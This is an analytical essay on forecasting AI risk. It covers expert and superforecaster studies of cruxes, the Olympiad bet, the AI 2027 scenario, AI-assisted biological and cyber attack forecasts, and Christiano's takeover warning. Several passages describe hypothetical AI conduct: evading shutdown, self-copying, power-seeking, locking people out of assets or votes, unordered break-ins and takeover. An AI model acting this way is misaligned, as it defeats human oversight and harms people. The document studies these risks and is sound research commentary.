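*Conditional Trees* tested whether careful interviews produce better cruxes than forecasting websites do. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then thought of events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date, often 2030. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A separate team turned the ideas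 into 75 questions so that the experts wouldn't have to spend their hour writing resolution criteria.

Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used those quick answers and other ratings to choose a shorter list, and the eight then spent about 20 minutes on each question on it. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving in 2030, the average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as the average popular one. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear about one time in 40. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

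The interview questions for 2030 scored about nine times higher than the popular ones, but they still averaged only about 1.2% of the maximum. The popular questions did so badly partly because nobody had written them as cruxes. Whether an AI will beat people at chess or make a film may be interesting in itself, but knowing the answer would barely change these forecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

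The comparison also favoured the interviews somewhat, since the researchers chose several of the interview questions for the high ratings the same eight people had given them in the quick round. With so few raters, one person can decide a ranking. The top question for 2030, which Manifold later copied, asked about AI systems freezing people's assets or keeping them from voting. Its average score was 3.55% of the maximum, but one superforecaster accounted for most of that. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gave the question a score of about 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%.

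The study is decent evidence that people who try to write informative questions do better than people who don't. It can't show which of its questions is best, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between any two of them.

Eleven experts who were more worried about AI also rated some of the questions, with four to six answering each one. They rated questions resolving by 2030 at 0.63% of the maximum on average, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. The question they rated highest, at almost 15%, was whether the world would still have no aligned, human-level AI by 2070. This is a problem for anyone who wants early warning, because these experts expected to learn about nine times as much from the later questions, which may resolve too late to help.

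Several answers together can change a forecast much more than any one of them alone. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four leading questions: the one about assets and votes, whether small groups could soon make a pathogen capable of causing extinction, whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI that sought power, and whether AI would kill a million people without an adequate response. If all four answers were yes, the group's average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. If all four were no, it would fall to about 0.3%. But two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their starting estimates since the main survey the previous summer, although none of these questions had resolved. Ordinary news or further thought had changed their estimates more than most of the cruxes were expected to.

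The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if an AI system locked many people out of their money or votes than if none did. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, accepted that such an event would suggest AI was dangerous, but pointed out that it might also frighten governments into acting, which could lower the overall risk.

A conditional forecast doesn't isolate what an event causes. New AI regulation might reduce the risk and still raise a sensible person's forecast of that risk, if governments would pass such rules only after something alarming. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a crux is meant to capture what an event would indicate about the world or what it would cause. Most people in FRI's studies seem to have answered in the first sense.

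### Two camps look for a crux

A question whose answer would change one person's mind may not settle a disagreement between two people. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people who disagreed strongly to find the cruxes together. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and who had been recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

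The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for a million years, so an AI takeover that spared most people would not count. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes had little to do with the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously since GPT-4.

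Each side here could state the other's best arguments in much the way the other side did. So it is hard to attribute the disagreement to sceptics not understanding the case for worry, as some critics had suspected after an earlier FRI tournament. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing. But another few weeks of discussion would probably not have closed a gap this wide.

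The two groups and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. This table gives the median answers for five of them. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't have to average out as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk after yes / no |
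|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two great powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
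| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Both groups favoured a question about their own side's authorities, but their other favourites had little in common. The concerned group cared about war, whether anyone had solved alignment in theory, and the dangerous abilities in the first row. The sceptics wanted to know whether a technology capable of killing everyone was on the way, whether an AI had swung an election on its own initiative, and whether developers had been forced to shut down an AI that sought power. They were not impressed by arguments with many steps but said actual demonstrations would impress them.

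Questions on several popular topics, including economic growth, mandatory testing of AI systems, AI becoming a partisan issue, and AI writing academic articles and hit apps, had no informational value for the median member of either group. The wording may be part of the reason. For instance, many participants thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, and the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

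The most valuable question for each group was whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable, since those people would presumably have a reason. But the question makes a poor early sign because it doesn't specify that reason. The median sceptic also wouldn't change their view if the alignment researchers became less worried, so a question that was excellent for the concerned group would, on average, leave the two camps further apart.

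### Closing one point of a 23-point gap

To find questions that would bring the camps together, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination, which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they should expect to disagree once the crux resolves. They calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The best question for the typical pair was the first in the table. It resolves yes if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities listed. An incident like the July 2026 attack would not be enough on its own to resolve it yes.

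The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. After a yes, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so they would disagree by about 30 points. After a no, Yael would fall to 19.4%, Blake would hardly move, and they would disagree by about 19. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers used a compromise of about 22%, and concluded that the crux should close 1.2 of the 22.7 points between the two, or about 5%. (That figure comes from their logarithmic measure. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 1.0.)

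The arithmetic shows where this convergence comes from. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the average gap afterwards is

0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points,

which is exactly the gap they have now, because Yael's possible later forecasts average to the present one. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap should shrink by about 1.8 points. The expected convergence therefore depends entirely on the two disagreeing about how likely a yes is. To test a long-run disagreement early, people need to find an early event to which they give different probabilities.

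Nearly all of the convergence would also come from the concerned group, which would relax a little if the testers found nothing. If they found all three abilities, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried but would still put the risk at only 1%, and that sceptic gave that result just a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues treat such events as red flags, which would cause alarm but are too unlikely to be worth much in expectation. They are still worth writing down, because a sceptic who said in 2023 that a certain finding would multiply their estimate of the risk by ten can't easily dismiss it if it appears.

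Five percent is disappointing after eight weeks of work. The researchers didn't ask how people would update on several cruxes at once, and the superforecasters' answers in *Conditional Trees* suggest that combinations would have a larger effect. Better questions may also exist. But 2030 is only about a tenth of the way from 2023 to 2100, and the groups disagreed partly about what would happen much later.

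### Disagreeing about when

Near the end of the project, a participant suggested a survey on longer periods and milder disasters. It covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, whether caused by misuse of AI or by AI acting on its own. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

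| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, although three of the 11 sceptics said never. Some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

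The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Machines have learned physical skills more slowly than mental ones, and even an AI that could do 95% of mental work might still need people for many important tasks. People might also decide not to use it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

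The groups may disagree about more than timing. The thousand-year figures combine very different outcomes, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. The groups also remained far apart on the chance of the worst outcomes before 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Still, the results suggest that some of the best early questions are about how soon AI moves from doing well on tests to running companies, laboratories and machines.

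Even then, people may disagree about whether the answer means catastrophe is more or less likely. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group gave that a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would prove that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would prove that people could control AI. The same disagreement would remain if MacAskill's side won the bet on explosive American growth.

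### Do accurate forecasters worry more?

One could also ask people who have forecast well what they think of the risk, instead of looking for events that bear on it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* argued for the sceptics on this basis, writing that when a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their good predictions, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

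From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with what had happened.

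Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

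If these four surprises were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they weren't independent, because one broad improvement in language models probably led to all four. If they count as a single surprise, the factor is closer to 2.5, the ratio of the two groups' average probabilities. Either way, the superforecasters' record is a weak reason to trust their judgment of AI in particular.

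The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups were also far too optimistic about technology to capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts more so. The experts seem to have expected more from technology in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend.

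The researchers then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, for AI as well as for the other dangers.

This weakens the commenter's argument, at least for now. The tournament's most accurate forecasters so far were no more or less worried than the rest, so neither camp can cite forecasting accuracy as support for its view. The experts did better at forecasting AI test results, but that is only weak evidence for their 3% estimate, because predicting that AI will pass an exam is different from knowing what it will do once it is that capable.

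The result doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. With 169 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Luck in the scores also shrinks the observed correlation, which is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of score variation that comes from skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would tend to appear as about 0.15, and a study of this size would miss it roughly half the time. Luck may well have played a large part, since there were only 38 questions on several unrelated subjects and the groups of participants differed so little in accuracy.

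Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the formula that assumed no change did so well. People who expect little to happen score well on such questions, and their scores don't show whether they would recognise a sharp break in a trend. The questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. But even a strong correlation between accuracy on these questions and forecasts for 2100 would only show what good forecasters believe about 2100, and they could all be wrong.

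### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad result also settled a well-known disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who had argued for years about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event on which their views differed and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces their statements. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, at one of the contests up to 2025, an AI built beforehand would win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to do so by the end of 2025. People usually describe this as a bet, though the published statements mention no stake.

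Yudkowsky and Christiano had some trouble setting the terms. They started from an existing challenge that required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was foolish, because a company could have the ability and keep it private, so he made his forecast about the ability itself. The market would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, traders argued over whether a new model would count if it solved the 2024 problems without having seen them before. Christiano ended the argument by saying that only the 2025 contest still counted, and only for systems built before it.

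AI systems reached the gold standard that July. The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now think there is about a two-in-three chance that Yudkowsky's view of this question was the better one. That is a respectable amount to learn from one event. But Yudkowsky's forecast allowed a chance as low as 16%. At that figure, his Brier score would be 0.71, which is better than Christiano's 0.85 but much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

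The result is some evidence that AI can improve faster than careful people expect, and a little evidence that progress comes in jumps rather than smoothly. It is almost no evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Neither man represented the relaxed side of that argument, and Christiano was one of the five alignment researchers whose opinions mattered so much to the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues included a crux about AI solving new mathematical problems, which was worth 0.29% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was slightly lower if the crux resolved yes than if it resolved no.

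The two men chose the Olympiad because the question was clear, would be settled soon and divided them. Those are good reasons, and few public disputes about AI have produced such a clear test. But two people's views of AI progress can lead them to different predictions on a question that has little bearing on the danger they both fear.

### Grading a whole story

Some forecasters put their expectations into a scenario instead of a list of questions. The best-known example is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. It gives a dated account of how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years, so readers can check the early parts before the later dates arrive.

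A scenario combines many predictions, and at least one of them is almost always false. If a story contains 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Its writers should expect four mistakes, so it isn't surprising when a critic finds one mistake or a supporter points to one success. The fair method is to list every checkable claim before looking at the results, and then grade them all.

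Detail also makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. In *Conditional Trees*, even superforecasters often gave answers implying that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction with or without that event, which is impossible, and the survey had to prompt them to try again. A conditional tree guards against this error better than a story does, because every branch has a probability.

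Graders should separate mistakes about speed from mistakes about direction. Suppose a scenario predicts that AI's score on a test will rise from 40 to 80 in a year, and it reaches 70. The prediction is false, but progress ran at three-quarters of the predicted pace. If most of the other measures are late by a similar amount, the scenario may still be a good guide to what happens next, though not to when. If some measures rise quickly while others don't move, the scenario is probably wrong about how one development leads to another, and changing the dates won't fix that.

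AI 2027 shows the limits of such grades especially clearly because it has two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, people slow down and keep control. Both endings follow from the same events up to the autumn of 2027, so even perfect grades on those events would not show which ending to expect, though they would be good evidence that the choice was coming soon.

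## Biological and cyber attacks carried out with AI help

Attacks by people using AI are the easiest AI worry to turn into a forecasting question. An epidemic or a blackout has a date, and people can count the dead or add up the losses. Some people plainly want to hurt others, so the dispute is about whether AI would help them succeed, and settling it doesn't require a theory of what machines want. Researchers can also test many of the skills an attacker would need, using volunteers and harmless materials, years before any attack.

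In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* presented forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if, by early 2026, an AI had matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing virus experiments that have gone wrong.

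This design avoids arguments about what counts as AI causing a disaster. The forecasters estimated the risk of an epidemic caused by people, by any means, with and without the AI result. The difference between the two estimates shows how much they thought the result mattered. But a resolver would have to establish that people caused the epidemic, which may be hard. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

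As with other rare disasters, a few years without an epidemic would do little to show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was the better estimate. The virology test produced a result within months. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

By their own figures, the experts should then have raised their forecasts fivefold. Forecasters probably did not make such a large increase. A later FRI survey of 77 forecasters, described below, found a median of 0.3% for a very similar event in 2028, although the AI result was already public. The two surveys had different panels, so the second group may never have thought the test was so important, or may have assumed that safeguards would offset the added risk. People may also overestimate how much a piece of news will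 change their minds. Asking the original 46 experts again would help to show which explanation is right.

### The same generation of models in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can help beginners carry out experiments, which is different from answering questions about them. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in a real laboratory, working four hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025, with some safety filters switched off. Participants received no teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using AI.

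The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, which was not a significant difference.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one because so few people finished. If AI had doubled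 the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the same period on computer-based tasks and found a very different result. Novices worked on hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The AI models often did even better on their own.

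A test score and a laboratory trial can give different results for several reasons. Experts write the test questions, so the AI gets a clear problem in the right technical language. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the answer makes sense and carry it out by hand. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

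Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found a cause other than a lack of "tacit knowledge" (know-how that people get only from practice), which many people had taken to be the barrier. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate at the hands-on part was therefore 41%, not the 21% the original count implied.

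Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Still, it is a reason to expect more people to succeed with newer models. Anyone who thinks practical skill is the main barrier should expect much less improvement.

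In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial slightly supports this view, since more than half of the internet group managed the cell task, which researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with the equipment and materials provided.

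### What forecasters expected from the trial

FRI collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared those forecasts with what happened.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
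| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner, though the groups were small. Forecasters thus expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did and to help more in the laboratory than it did. Checking only one of these forecasts would suggest that experts underestimate the danger if it was the virology forecast, or exaggerate it if it was the laboratory one.

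Parry and colleagues then asked whether the result changed anyone's view of the larger risk, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median started lower and fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

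The survey also asked respondents how future results would change their forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. The experts in FRI's earlier study had said that a good score on a written test would raise the risk much more than that, although a laboratory result is more direct evidence of what a beginner can do. At least one of the two panels probably misjudged how much its evidence should change the forecast.

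Forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the experiment were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If bad advice hurt results as much as Rodriguez and colleagues think, the 7% forecast may well be too low. This is an unusually good early question because it has a number, a method and a control group, and people who disagree about the danger have reason to expect different results.

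Trials like this are slow, though. One of the organisers wrote in an account published by METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. The organiser suggests running one about every six months alongside the quicker written tests. Novices are also only one kind of attacker. Measuring whether AI helps a team of trained scientists do something new would be much harder, and nobody can responsibly run the most realistic version of that experiment.

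### From a trial to a number of deaths

Even a perfect trial would measure only one of the factors that determine the risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the others for attacks by individuals and very small groups. The calculation multiplies the number of people in the world with a given level of training by the share who could make a dangerous virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths the epidemic would cause.

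Suppose AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if nobody took further precautions. The average toll would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the 1.0% figure. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar but slightly lower estimates.

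People can check only some steps in the chain. A trial can measure how many beginners could make a virus, and exercises can measure how often the authorities would stop them. But the calculation also assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in any year, which no experiment can measure. If the true figure were ten times higher, the risk would be too, whatever the AI could do.

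Past attempts to forecast such attacks give little reason for confidence. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007, which may count as such an attack, but most people who heard the forecast were probably imagining something far worse.

### One disaster or a rising total

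Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks, so there are more events to count, but early questions still focused on single disasters. The question by dschwarz and will_aldred about an AI cyberattack doing $1 billion of damage to infrastructure in a G20 country resolved no, as nearly everyone expected. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) also resolved no, although it required only that a major attack before 2025 use a language model "in some important way". But an attacker who wrote malicious code with a chatbot's help would have had no reason to tell anyone, so this resolution is weaker evidence than it seems that no such attack happened.

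Forecasters have used the FBI's annual totals for cybercrime losses for years because questions about them are easy to resolve. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the total monetary value of victim losses* (2019) gave the 2018 total as $2.7 billion, and its *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) gave $6.9 billion for 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute put the 2025 total at nearly $21 billion when it asked its LEAP panel to forecast future losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counted 1,008,597 complaints, compared with 49,711 in 2001.

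| Median expert's forecast of losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts also saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if progress is rapid. Many expected AI-assisted deception to drive the increase, through faked voices and video, automated selection of victims and messages written for each person.

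These forecasts are clear, but their results will be hard to interpret. Reported losses grew by about 37% a year from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. If they kept growing at 27%, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid AI progress. Losses of $70 billion would therefore mean that growth had slowed, and would not show that AI had made cybercrime worse. To show that, someone would have to work out whether growth would have slowed more without AI.

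A laboratory trial can measure AI's effect by including a control group without AI, but national fraud figures have no such comparison. Sorting the complaints by whether AI was involved helps a little. *FBI: Americans lost a record $21 billion to cybercrime last year* (2026) reports that the bureau counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its 2025 figures, recording 22,300 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $21 billion total. The true share is probably higher, since a victim who believes a faked voice is real can't report it as AI, and nobody can tell from a well-written email whether AI wrote it. The official figure could also rise as people learn to suspect AI, without any change in what criminals do.

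### A marked rise

On 3 November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin reported that software companies were finding and fixing far more weaknesses than before, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

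The warning seems to have been a good one, but nobody could score it because it included no number and the agency that made the prediction also judged the result. If the rise began in September, it was already under way when experts said they had not seen a matching increase. A forecasting question that closed on 3 November and relied on official statements might well have resolved no. Questions about attacks also need to allow time for victims to notice, investigate and report them.

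Predictions about cyber attacks also need a baseline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) used a monthly count of organisations whose data criminals had stolen and threatened to publish. The count was 965 in March 2025 and 528 in April. With swings this large, a doubling from one month to the next could be chance, and only a rise lasting several months would be good evidence of a real increase.

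The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits the worry that AI will let more people do what skilled criminals already could, but it is little evidence that AI will enable attacks beyond any human attacker's ability. People also chose to launch these attacks, unlike the break-ins that AI agents carried out without orders.

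NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts that AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure will come within two years. An attack that slows down a water company's billing system for an afternoon could fulfil this prediction, though most readers will picture a blackout. A forecaster would therefore want to add a minimum number of people who lose power or water, and a minimum duration.

Small losses are a poor guide to a disaster on that scale. The FBI's 2025 total works out at roughly $20,000 per complaint. Much of it is fraud, and a criminal who wants money has little reason to turn off a power grid. Fraud could triple while the grid became safer, or it could fall because banks got better at blocking payments, even as a hostile government used AI to prepare one enormous attack. The length of the longest power cut or hospital shutdown that a cyberattack causes each year would be a better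 proxy, though a noisier one.

### When a warning prevents the attack

A good prediction of an attack can turn out false because people believed it and took precautions. The person who gave the warning will then look like an alarmist.

FRI's biology study shows how large this effect could be. Its experts estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25% a year. The risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If those figures held for ten years, the chance of avoiding such an epidemic would be 88% without the precautions and 96% with them. Because a decade without a major epidemic is likely either way, it could not show whether the precautions had been necessary.

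The remedy is to write two forecasts, one for a world with the precautions and one for a world without them. Only one can resolve, but people can check separately whether the precautions are in place and whether they work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the AI models despite the safeguards. On that evidence, the precautions of 2025 were too weak to be a major reason that no attack occurred.

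It also helps to compare places that took different precautions. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on fixing computers that might have misread the date, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster, but sceptics can point out that countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. For cyberattacks, researchers can compare similar companies with good and bad defences. Such comparisons are much less useful for epidemics, because a virus released in a country with weak rules would soon reach countries with strict ones.

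In its account of the laboratory trial, METR advises AI companies to build safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them, because good ones take months to develop. Following this sensible advice would make the confirming event less likely. The experts' 0.4% forecast assumed DNA screening, among other conditions, so a legislator should not take the low figure as evidence that screening is unnecessary.

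## AI systems escaping human control

On 9 November 2026, opening three nights of lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Unlike an AI-assisted attack, a takeover would not require a person who means harm. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, once led alignment work at OpenAI, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He says he speaks as a private citizen. His warning looks like a good candidate for a forecasting question because it has a deadline and he explained what he meant by a takeover.

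### Writing the takeover question

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, recorded a definition of takeover in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

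The probability is less definite. Christiano found it hard to say how high a "high" risk was, but called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reduced this comparison to a single figure, but any risk above about 3% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%.

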